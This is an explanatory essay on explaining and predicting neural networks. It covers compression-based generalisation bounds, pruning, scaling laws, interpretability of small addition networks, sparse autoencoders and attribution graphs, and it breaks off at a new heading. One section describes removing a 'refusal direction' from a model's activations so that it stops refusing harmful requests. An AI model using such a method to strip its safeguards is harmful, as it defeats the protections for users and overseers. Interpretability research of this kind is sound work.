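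Even in the weaker networks, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but this wasn't enough to keep complex functions from outweighing simple ones. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions, so a function's probability has to halve with each bit to compensate. The researchers saw a similar pattern in small image classifiers, but they expect that large language models also depend on other preferences that come from training.

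### What a short description guarantees

A short description can also provide a guarantee that a network's success on its training examples wasn't luck.

1. Choose a function before looking at any data. The chance that its error rate on m random examples is lower than its true error rate by ε or more is at most e^(−2mε²).
2. At most 2ᶜ functions have a description of exactly C bits. The chance that any of them looks that much better than it is comes to at most 2ᶜ × e^(−2mε²).
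3. Set this chance equal to a small number δ and solve for ε:

ε = √[(C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m].

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate is then at most the observed rate plus ε. With a million examples and δ = 1%, a function that takes 10,000 bits to describe has a true error rate at most 5.9 percentage points above the observed one. At a million bits, the margin is 59 points. Beyond about 2.9 million bits, it exceeds 100 points, so the bound rules nothing out.

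Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used a refined version of this argument in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* to obtain the first guarantees better than random guessing for such models. To make a version of GPT-2 small (124 million weights) highly compressible, they let training change its random starting weights only along a limited number of directions and stored those changes with low precision.

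| Measure on new documents | Guaranteed limit | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model's top choice of next token is wrong | 96.4% | 99.99% |
| Right token is not among its top 100 | 58.3% | 99.8% |
| Bits needed per token | 12.12 | 15.62 |

The model is thus guaranteed to choose the right next token at least 3.6% of the time, but it is a poor model that often wrote ungrammatical text. It needed 10.53 bits per token on new text, while an ordinary GPT-2 small needed 4.35. The ordinary model's weights took up so many bits, however, that its guarantee was 70.76 bits per token, which is far worse than guessing.

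Later methods give guarantees for better models. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) stored each weight in about four bits. *Requential Coding* improved on its guarantees with a code that needs about one bit per weight for models trained on 20 tokens per weight. At one bit per weight, a model with a billion weights would take about 125 megabytes instead of the usual two gigabytes. Among models with equal loss, the larger ones needed fewer bits in total, despite having up to a hundred times as many weights.

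That is strong evidence that trained networks are simpler than their size suggests, but only if simplicity is measured in bits. Someone reading day and night would need about three months to read the 125 megabytes. The code only records which samples to train on, so the reader wouldn't learn from it how the network works.

### Shrinking a finished network

Engineers shrink networks to save memory and money. One way is *quantisation*, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Training normally uses 16 or 32 bits per weight, and the best methods reduce this to four or fewer with only a minor loss in performance. At four bits per weight, Llama 3 70B would fit in 35 gigabytes instead of 140.

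*Pruning* removes parts of a network. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, pruned models that contain many small subnetworks called *experts*, only a few of which process any given token. One such model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers. Jha removed the half that contributed least on a set of texts that was mostly code, which reduced the model from 36 billion weights to 19 billion. Its score didn't measurably change on one programming test and fell by 4.5 percentage points on another. Its predictions of general conversation became much worse, with its uncertainty rising from the equivalent of a choice among about five equally likely tokens to a choice among about twelve.

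People can prune a model without understanding what the removed parts did. Jha ranked the experts by simple statistics, such as how often the model used them and how strong their output was. The ranking that worked best on Qwen did 12.8 points worse than another ranking on Google's Gemma 4, and that other ranking failed badly on Qwen when Jha removed more experts. If people understood why half the experts could be removed, they could presumably tell in advance which ranking to use.

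Shrinking a network does not always make it much faster, either. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that removing half the neurons inside the experts cut memory use to 61% of the original. The pruned models processed input 27% faster but generated text only about 1% faster.

*Distillation*, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, saves computation more reliably. A network with a tenth of the weights does roughly a tenth of the arithmetic for each token. In 2019, researchers at Hugging Face distilled Google's language model BERT into a network that was 40% smaller and 60% faster and kept 97% of BERT's performance on a set of language tests.

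These savings are worth a lot of money, but they are modest compared with those from the digit test for Rule 90. AI weather models come closer, but in their case the network is itself the shortcut, and it speeds up a simulation of the atmosphere. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut to a large language model's answers.

### Predicting the average but not the ability

The best evidence that some results of training have a real shortcut comes from *scaling laws*, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text. The loss is the average of ln(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

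loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For 10 billion weights and 200 billion tokens, it gives about 2.13, which corresponds to a typical probability of 12% for the right token. A pocket calculator can work this out in seconds, while training the model takes about 10²² operations. Finding the formula was expensive, but it can be reused for later models of the same kind.

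A scaling law predicts only a model's average loss, but most people want to know what the model will be able to do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably with lower loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others it jumped, fluctuated, got worse, or showed no clear trend. The pattern could also depend on details of the test. On a set of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a smooth curve in another's, which used a different number of answer choices, among other differences.

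A defender of scaling laws can reply that loss may still determine ability, even if the relationship is irregular. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size and design. Knowing this would help someone choose between two designs, but it wouldn't show which abilities will appear at a loss no model has reached.

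Chance also affects which abilities a model learns. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes tasks that some models solve reliably while others of the same size fail entirely, depending on the random seed. Experiments with ten seeds at each of several sizes linked the sudden appearance of an ability to the moment a model learns which earlier tokens to use for the task. The scaling formula has no term for the seed, so it predicts the same loss for a model that can do the task and one of the same size that can't.

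Individual answers are even harder to predict from averages. After Jha removed half of Qwen's experts, the model solved 147 of 164 programming problems, compared with 146 before. But the result changed on nine problems, with five newly solved and four newly failed. A version with a quarter of its experts left even had a lower average loss on code than one with three eighths left, yet solved 7 percentage points fewer problems.

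### Control by a single direction

Some behaviours are easy to control from inside a network. A language model's *activations* are the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Llama 3 70B has 8,192 of them per token at each layer, so each list is a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in this space by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed the component of the activations along that direction, and refused harmless ones when they added to it. They found such a direction in all 13 models they tested, including Llama 3 70B.

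By Woodward's standard this explains something, since it tells us what to change inside the network to change the outcome. Of the evidence so far, it best supports the idea that people can follow what a trained network does. But it doesn't show how the model recognises a harmful request, which takes many layers before the direction has its effect. Researchers have worked out complete mechanisms for a few small networks, such as one that does addition on a clock face, but people can control a behaviour without knowing its full mechanism. Developers also train models to refuse, so other behaviours may not be as easy to isolate.

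### Watches, rooms and software

The economist Herbert Simon gave a general reason to expect complex systems to be understandable. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) told a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches had about 1,000 parts each. If the phone rang while Tempus was working, his unfinished watch fell apart and he had to start again. Hora built stable units of ten parts, joined ten of those into a larger unit, and joined ten larger units into a watch. When he was interrupted, he lost only the unit he was working on.

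Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption with each part added. Tempus assembles 1,000 parts without an interruption only about four times in 100,000 attempts, whereas Hora completes about 90% of his ten-part units on the first try. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long, but the ratio is closer to 2,000, since Tempus needs an average of 2.3 million steps per watch and Hora about 1,170. If complex things have to arise in stages, those with stable intermediate parts will appear far sooner.

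Simon thought that the resulting systems would usually be *nearly decomposable*, meaning that interactions within each part are much stronger than those between parts. His example was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, temperatures even out within hours in each room but take days to even out across the building. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track what happens. This coarse-graining makes the system shorter to describe, quicker to calculate and easier to follow.

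Software engineers have a further reason to build in separate parts, because they have to predict what their changes will do. A program with 1,000 functions has 499,500 pairs of functions that might affect each other. If the engineers group the functions into 100 modules of ten, and each module interacts with the others only through one fixed interface, they have to consider only 4,500 pairs of functions within modules and 4,950 pairs of modules. The computer scientist David Parnas recommended in 1972 that each module hide a decision its makers might later change, so that they could change it without rewriting the rest.

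Modular software is easier to follow, but it isn't necessarily faster to predict. Dividing a program for Rule 30 into modules, for example, wouldn't create a shortcut for predicting its output.

It is less clear that trained networks are nearly decomposable. Training adjusts all the weights together, and each adjustment depends on the current values of the others, so finished parts aren't assembled one at a time. An interruption loses little work because engineers can restart from the last saved copy, so the pressure that favoured Hora is mostly absent. Networks may still learn in stages, with later abilities building on earlier ones, but nothing requires the results of each stage to stay separate.

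Selection for performance alone can produce systems that are very hard to break down into separate parts. In 1996 the engineer Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit that distinguished two tones, testing each candidate on a real chip. The winning circuit relied on physical quirks of that chip. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. A human designer would have avoided such interactions because they are hard to predict, but Thompson selected circuits only for correct output.

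Simon recognised that some important complex systems might lack this structure, and that we could largely fail to observe or understand them. The parts we know how to separate may therefore be a biased sample of what exists.

Jha's pruning experiments included a test of how separable a language model's experts are. If they were separable, keeping only the specialists in code would produce a good coding model. Jha scored each expert by how much more it contributed to code than to general text, and kept those with the highest scores. This worked worse than keeping the experts that contributed most to code, regardless of what else they contributed to. The more weight Jha gave to specialisation, the worse the model became. Even a model that only writes code seems to need many experts that serve all kinds of text.

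## How much do current explanations of neural networks leave out?

Researchers have worked out how a few small networks do arithmetic, in enough detail to predict nearly all of their output. In large language models, they have traced parts of the computation behind some answers, but much of the activity remains uninterpreted. The *residual* is the part of a network's activity or behaviour that a proposed explanation doesn't reproduce. Whether the network uses the residual matters more than how large it is.

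### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer with just over 200,000 weights. The model adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and wraps round at 113, as a clock wraps round at 12, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised them, but after about 10,000 rounds of training it could add the other pairs too.

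The network turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes ka/113 of a full turn, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. Each possible answer c then gets the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score nearly as high as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is eight too high is 112/113 of a turn (almost a full turn) away from the right one, so it scores 0.998 instead of 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is eight too high scores about 1.4.

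This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed all the other frequencies, the network did slightly better. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss fell to about a fifth of its original value. The remaining 5% therefore did not improve the network's predictions, and some of it may have been left over from the memorising stage.

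### A small leftover with a job to do

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that some networks add in a different way, which they called the pizza algorithm. A pizza network places the two numbers on a circle but then takes the midpoint between them. The midpoint's angle is the average of the two numbers' angles, so the network has to double it to get their sum. Other networks use a variety of still more complex procedures, according to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics.

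Zhong's group confirmed the doubling by running every input, without explaining how the neurons did it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve with rectangles, one rectangle per neuron. With angles in suitable units, the area is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full turn and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is the same score as before, apart from the constant. In the network they studied most closely, the rectangles came within 3% to 5% of the true area.

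The pizza algorithm works poorly when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre and has no clear direction. Yet the clock formula, which doesn't have this weakness, fitted the network's scores better than the pizza formula did (98% of the variation against 86%). Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a faint second frequency in most neurons, at twice the main one. Doubling the frequency makes opposite points coincide, so the second signal is strongest where the first one fails.

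For most neurons, the main frequency accounted for over 96% of the variation in the input. An investigator who stopped there would have discarded the correction as noise. The residual in the clock network was about as small and did nothing useful, so we can't tell from the percentage explained whether a residual matters.

Sometimes a residual is large only because researchers describe the network in the wrong terms. Networks can also learn to multiply and wrap round at a prime number, but the usual analysis of these networks found every frequency in use, with no obvious pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this happened because the analysis used frequencies suited to addition. When wrapping round at 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Arranging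 the numbers by exponent revealed only a few active frequencies and showed that the network multiplies by adding exponents.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it gives

A good explanation of why a network works should make it easier to prove that it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to score explanations. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then proved minimum accuracies for them using different amounts of understanding of how the models work.

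The simple explanation is that the network attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. Given 50, 49, 49 and 49, it puts 53% of its attention on the 50, which is just enough to make 50 the output if the copying is perfect.

| Method of proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
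| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation, and assume the worst about the rest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but assume worst cases that can't occur together | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method works because the network's output mixes contributions from the numbers it attends to. If the right answer scores highest in every simpler mixture, it also scores highest in the full one. The third method needs about 70 million times fewer operations than the first, but the accuracy it guarantees is far below the true 99.9%. The shortfall comes from parts of the network that the explanation treats as zero but that aren't quite zero.

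These parts are small, but nobody knows how they combine. Suppose a hundred errors each add or subtract 1. If they are independent, the total is usually around 10, but without information about how they are related, a proof has to allow for 100. The problem is worse when errors multiply through several stages. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They call such errors *structureless noise*, and suspect there is often no short, readable reason why they don't build up.

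The accuracy they could guarantee also depended heavily on how they bounded the errors. After they simplified one part of the network, a standard bound on what they had discarded guaranteed an accuracy of 0.0003%, while a better bound guaranteed 63% for the same network and explanation. Yip and colleagues also got loose bounds with the rectangles. The upper limits they could prove for the error ranged from 48% to 70%, over ten times the error they measured.

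An alternative is to assume that unexplained errors behave like typical random numbers, which gives an estimate instead of a guarantee. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for wide networks with random weights. The method uses the weights to calculate how the averages, spreads and similar statistics of the neurons' values change from layer to layer. With the same number of arithmetic operations, it estimates the network's average output more accurately than averaging its outputs on random inputs. But random networks contain only noise, and the method still has to work on trained networks, which mix structure and noise.

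### Tiny networks that resist explanation

Even very small trained networks can be hard to analyze in this way. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. In the family ARC has studied most, each network takes a sequence of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest.

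ARC's strict standard requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights, without trying examples. ARC scores the explanation in bits of surprise. Checking a weight's sign adds one bit if either sign was equally likely, and any unexplained accuracy adds further bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total does not exceed the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

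The network for sequences of two numbers has 10 weights. ARC checked their signs and the sizes of four of them (14 bits), made four comparisons (4 bits), and found two pairs of quantities that were equal to within one part in 2,048 (22 bits). These 40 bits imply that the network is wrong about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the measured rate. ARC also thinks it more or less understands a 32-weight network for sequences of three numbers.

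ARC has not managed to explain a network with 432 weights and 16 neurons, which processes ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Five of the neurons track the largest number so far, either overall or leaving out one of the recent entries. ARC extended this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 neurons. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to neurons in its own design.

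Readers who took up the challenge made more progress on some of the neurons. In the comments, *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)* gives a formula for four neurons that accounts for 99.2% of the variation in their activity, but leaves ten others unexamined. Another reader reported that removing almost any neuron greatly reduced the network's accuracy, so few of the neurons can be unnecessary.

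The trouble can't be the length of the description, since 432 weights fit in less than two kilobytes. But each neuron can be on or off at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns, far too many to check one by one. ARC needs a way of reasoning about them in groups, and has found one only for the smallest networks. By contrast, the addition network has about 500 times as many weights but a regular structure that a few formulas capture. (Nobody has met ARC's standard for it in full, as the loose bounds on the rectangles show.)

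### Dictionaries for language models

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for combinations of neurons that each correspond to a single concept. The most popular tool for this has been the *sparse autoencoder*.

1. Record the model's activations at one layer while it reads a lot of text.
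2. From each token's activations, compute a score for every entry in a much larger dictionary of *features*, and set all but a few dozen scores to zero.
3. Give each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Multiply each direction by its score and add up the results.
4. Adjust the scoring and the directions until the total is as close as possible to the original activations.
5. Read the passages in which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "Texas".

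The features that a sparse autoencoder finds never quite add up to the model's original activations. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2024 that this reconstruction error falls as the dictionary of features grows, but levels off above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used models from Google and Meta to test how much of this error a simple linear formula could predict from the original activations.

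It predicted about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. It predicted the error's size even better, accounting for 70% to 95% of the variation in most layers. Larger dictionaries also failed on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. So the dictionaries consistently miss certain directions, and some of these probably correspond to features that a larger dictionary would learn.

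As dictionaries grew, the predictable part of the error shrank. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same across dictionaries of very different sizes, as long as the number of active features per token was fixed. Allowing more active features reduced it, but that makes the explanation of every token longer. When Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on the unpredictable part alone, the dictionaries reconstructed it poorly and their features were harder to interpret.

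Choosing the active features more carefully reduced the stubborn part only slightly, but applying a linear formula to the output of dictionaries from earlier layers reduced it more. Some of what looks inexplicable at one layer is therefore a simple function of what researchers have already captured at earlier layers.

### Tracing one answer

Labelled features show what a model represents, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. In the Anthropic study *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced *attribution graphs* to trace those steps. They trained a dictionary of features to replace the model's neurons. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and the later ones. The model with these substitutions is called a *replacement model*.

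In an 18-layer model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, so the two probably agree more often on ordinary text.

To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the replacement. They copy the original model's attention (which earlier tokens it drew on) and hold it fixed. Wherever the features give the wrong output, the researchers add an *error node* containing the exact difference from the original. The corrected version then matches the original exactly however wrong the features are, so the match is no evidence that they are right. The researchers then calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and remove the minor ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour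 explained by a fifth.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model both reasoned in two steps and used a memorised association.

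Such experiments are good evidence that a mechanism is real, but not that it is complete. Lindsey and colleagues judged that they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they had no fixed criterion for a satisfying graph. They wrote that even in the successful cases, they had captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some of what the graph leaves unexplained is in its error nodes, which have no inputs, so nobody can trace where their contents came from. More is in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. For example, when a model abbreviated "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no role in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues think that the word acted mainly by changing which tokens the model attended to. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a newer method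 that addresses this gap by identifying the signals that cause a model to attend to one token from another. It works on the original model, without a replacement model.

An explanation may also need to cover more or less of a model depending on which output it is meant to explain. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched for the part of a model's computation that best reproduces its output. A small part, mostly in the early layers, was enough to reproduce the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The rest of the computation presumably matters more for unlikely tokens, which may be the ones that interest safety researchers.

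Developers can also train models to be easier to explain. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They could then isolate small, readable circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quoted string in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These *sparse-weight models* were less capable than ordinary models of the same size. Larger ones offered a better trade-off between capability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Explaining a sparse model also doesn't explain the ordinary models that people use.

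### More than one explanation can fit

Anyone who claims that a network carries out an algorithm has to say which parts of the network correspond to which steps. Philosophers have long worried that such a correspondence is too easy to find, because under a clever enough translation almost any object carries out almost any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects this worry to neural networks.

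One of their examples uses four switches, A, B, C and D. A circuit checks whether A matches B and whether C matches D, and then whether the two results agree. A different device also checks whether A matches B, but it computes the final answer directly from all four switches, and no part of it compares C with D. Yet we can define a new quantity, whether the device's first result agrees with its final answer, which is "yes" exactly when C matches D. Described in these terms, the device carries out the circuit's algorithm, including the comparison of C with D that none of its parts makes.

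Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a general version in 2025. Under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm if the translation may be any function. This is because activations usually still determine the input, so a powerful translation can compute every step of the algorithm by itself. The researchers demonstrated this on language models with random weights, which couldn't work out who receives the drink in a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". A flexible translation still matched the models perfectly to an algorithm that can.

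Researchers usually respond by allowing only simple translations, such as linear ones. That blocks the trick, but anything the network represents in a more complicated way stays in the residual. Geiger and colleagues suggest looking at how well an explanation generalises and what it predicts. A translation fitted to a random network should do badly on new cases.

Another solution is to count the length of the explanation. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, split the cost of describing a network into two parts:

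length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the network.

If an explanation has to include the translation that relates it to the network, a translation that does all the computation itself makes the explanation long. "It computes a function" is very short, but the corrections it needs are as long as the network. Gauderis and colleagues recommend fixing how accurate the explanation must be and looking for the shortest one that is accurate enough. They admit that an explanation's length depends on what the reader already knows, so in practice they measure the length of a formal description instead.

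Even with fair scoring, two explanations at different levels of detail can both be right. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract algorithm that covers networks with different circuits for addition. That algorithm may be the better explanation of why these networks can all add, but predicting when a pizza network is likely to fail requires the details of its circuit.

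### What is in the residual?

What an explanation of a neural network leaves out may consist of structure that current methods miss, noise that doesn't affect what the network does, or computation that can't be described briefly. Each possibility predicts different results.

| What the residual is | If researchers remove it | If they find a better method |
|---|---|---|
| Structure that present methods miss | The network does worse | The total description gets shorter |
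| Noise that does no work | The network does as well or better | There is nothing more to find |
| Computation with no short form | The network does worse | The explanation grows as fast as the corrections shrink |

The unexplained part of Nanda's addition network passed the removal test for noise, while explanations of the multiplication networks clearly missed structure. The evidence for language models is mixed. Engels and colleagues found that leaving out either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the error harms a model's predictions, roughly in proportion to that part's size, which suggests that the model uses both.

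Removing part of an activation may do harm simply by putting the model in an unusual state. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that the errors of sparse autoencoders did more damage than random changes of the same size, which seemed to show that the errors contained something important. Later studies compared them with changes that point from one real activation towards another, and the difference disappeared. A fair test therefore has to replace the error with something equally natural, such as the error from a different text.

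A removal test also has to include the right inputs. In a pizza network, the faint second frequency matters most when the two input numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. A residual that matters only when the input contains a secret password would look like noise in almost any removal test.

Chaitin's theorem rules out a general proof that a large residual has no short form, but researchers can test their methods on networks whose contents they control. They could train several networks on the same simple rule, each with a different number of random exceptions to memorise. The exceptions have no short form, so a sound method should leave a residual that grows with their number and nearly vanishes when there are none. If a large residual remains in the network with no exceptions, the cause is probably a flaw in the method or needless complexity that training added.

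## Can a system be explained by what it was optimised for?

Explaining a neural network by its internal parts usually leaves some of its behaviour unexplained. We can instead explain a system by its objective, meaning whatever training, evolution or an engineer optimised it to achieve. Such an explanation can fit in one sentence and still predict a lot. But it works only if we know which objective the system really follows, which can be hard to find out, even for the people who trained it.

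### A chess player made of cells

The Game of Life can run any computer program, so some starting pattern would make it play chess against itself. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered how someone could predict what such a pattern would do next.

The pattern would be enormous. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing a universal computer would take about 10¹³ cells, enough to fill a screen three kilometres across at one millimetre per cell. By Dennett's rough figures, working out a move cell by cell would take about 10¹⁸ updates, with a few trillion cells each updated a few hundred thousand times.

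Someone who knows chess can make a good guess in a minute if they realise that the cells are playing chess and know which cells stand for which pieces. They ask what a good player would do in that position. If White can give checkmate, White probably will. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*. We treat the system as if it had goals and information, and expect it to do whatever serves those goals.

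Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-grainings had to be exactly right from every starting row, whereas the chess description applies only to a very special starting pattern. Even then it can fail, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift into the machine and break it. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett had already called predicting a chess computer from its physics a "pointless and herculean labor", though possible in principle. People normally turn to the physics when something has gone wrong, for example when a computer doesn't respond because it isn't plugged in.

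The intentional stance rarely singles out one chess move. Dennett thought it could usually eliminate only about 90% of the legal moves. A position in the middle of a game typically allows about 30, so about three would remain. If three remained at every turn of a game with 40 moves by each side, the game could still go in 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, different ways.

Yet we can often predict who will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, pointed out in 2008 that we can expect Garry Kasparov to beat a weaker player without knowing which moves he will make. Anyone who could predict all of Kasparov's moves could play as well as he does. The rating system that chess players use makes the prediction precise. If one player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

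1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Under the Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 91%, and a player with an 800-point lead has one of 99%. The calculation takes a few seconds and doesn't involve any moves. For two equally rated players it gives 50%, so knowing that both are trying to win doesn't help us predict the result.

### The route and the errors

Knowing a system's goal also lets us predict what would happen if the goal were different, which is what Woodward asks of an explanation. If an engineer reversed a chess program's scoring of positions, so that it favoured losing ones, we could expect it to start giving away its pieces.

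A chess program's goal of winning doesn't tell us which route it will take. A program that is a queen ahead can win in many ways, and that goal fits all of them equally well. The networks that learned addition by the clock and pizza algorithms had the same objective, so it can't explain why they work differently.

The goal also doesn't explain mistakes. A chess program that searches only six moves ahead may sacrifice one pawn after another to push the loss of its queen beyond the sixth move. The sacrifices make defeat more likely, so the goal of winning doesn't account for them. We can explain them only if we know how far ahead the program searches, which is a fact about its mechanism.

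Dennett thought it reasonable to accept some errors in return for a simpler description. He imagined two gamblers betting on a noisy series of dots. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern that is wrong less often but takes much more work to apply. Both can get rich, and Jones may do better by placing more bets. Dennett held that both patterns are real. Which one to use depends on how serious the errors are, so a simple pattern that suits a gambler who can afford to lose some bets may not suit an engineer who has to prevent one particular failure.

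### Predicting a language model's mistakes

The training objective can sometimes help predict mistakes too. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned about language models the way biologists reason about animals. A bird called Clark's nutcracker stores thousands of seeds each year and must find them again, so we'd expect it to have a good memory for places, and experiments show that it does. Language models spend most of their training predicting the next word of internet text, so the researchers expected them to do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. They expected the likelihood of the input to matter too, but less.

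They tested these predictions on tasks where probability shouldn't matter. A shift cipher, for instance, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, and the same method decodes every message. They took sentences from news articles, made less likely versions by replacing some of the words, and made very unlikely ones by also shuffling the word order.

| Task for GPT-4 | Comparison | Accuracy |
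|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Likely or unlikely answer | 51% or 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Likely or unlikely answer | 97% or 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common or rare version of the game | 42% or 23% |
| Encode a shift cipher | Likely or unlikely input | 21% or 11% |

For example, when "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" was encoded in a cipher with an unusual shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

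The researchers explain such errors with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given the coded message is proportional to

P(message | answer) × P(answer).

Only one answer fits the message exactly, so how common each answer is in English shouldn't matter. But suppose the model decodes imperfectly and estimates that the coded letters fit the right answer only 20 times better than a wrong one. If the wrong answer is 1,000 times more common in English, multiplying the two factors gives it a score 50 times higher than the right answer's.

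The objective alone doesn't predict the errors. A perfect predictor of the next word would decode every message correctly, because the correct answer is what comes next. Predicting the errors also requires assuming that the model has learned the cipher imperfectly and fills the gaps with its knowledge of ordinary text. McCoy and colleagues state this assumption openly, and it is reasonable, but it concerns how the model falls short of its objective.

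In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that it had also trained to solve problems by writing out its reasoning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1. On the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The difference between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with *i*, o1 sorted the list much more reliably into alphabetical order than into reverse.

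The amount of text that o1 wrote while reasoning also showed effects of the old objective. o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but it needed far more text to do so.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that o1 shows the effects of training both to predict text and to reason. That is plausible, but an explanation with two objectives is harder to test, because any improvement can be attributed to the reasoning training and any remaining error to text prediction. The explanation could rule out some results only if it specified in advance how large each effect should be. The figures are also two years old, and much stronger reasoning models have appeared since.

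### Inferring a goal from behaviour

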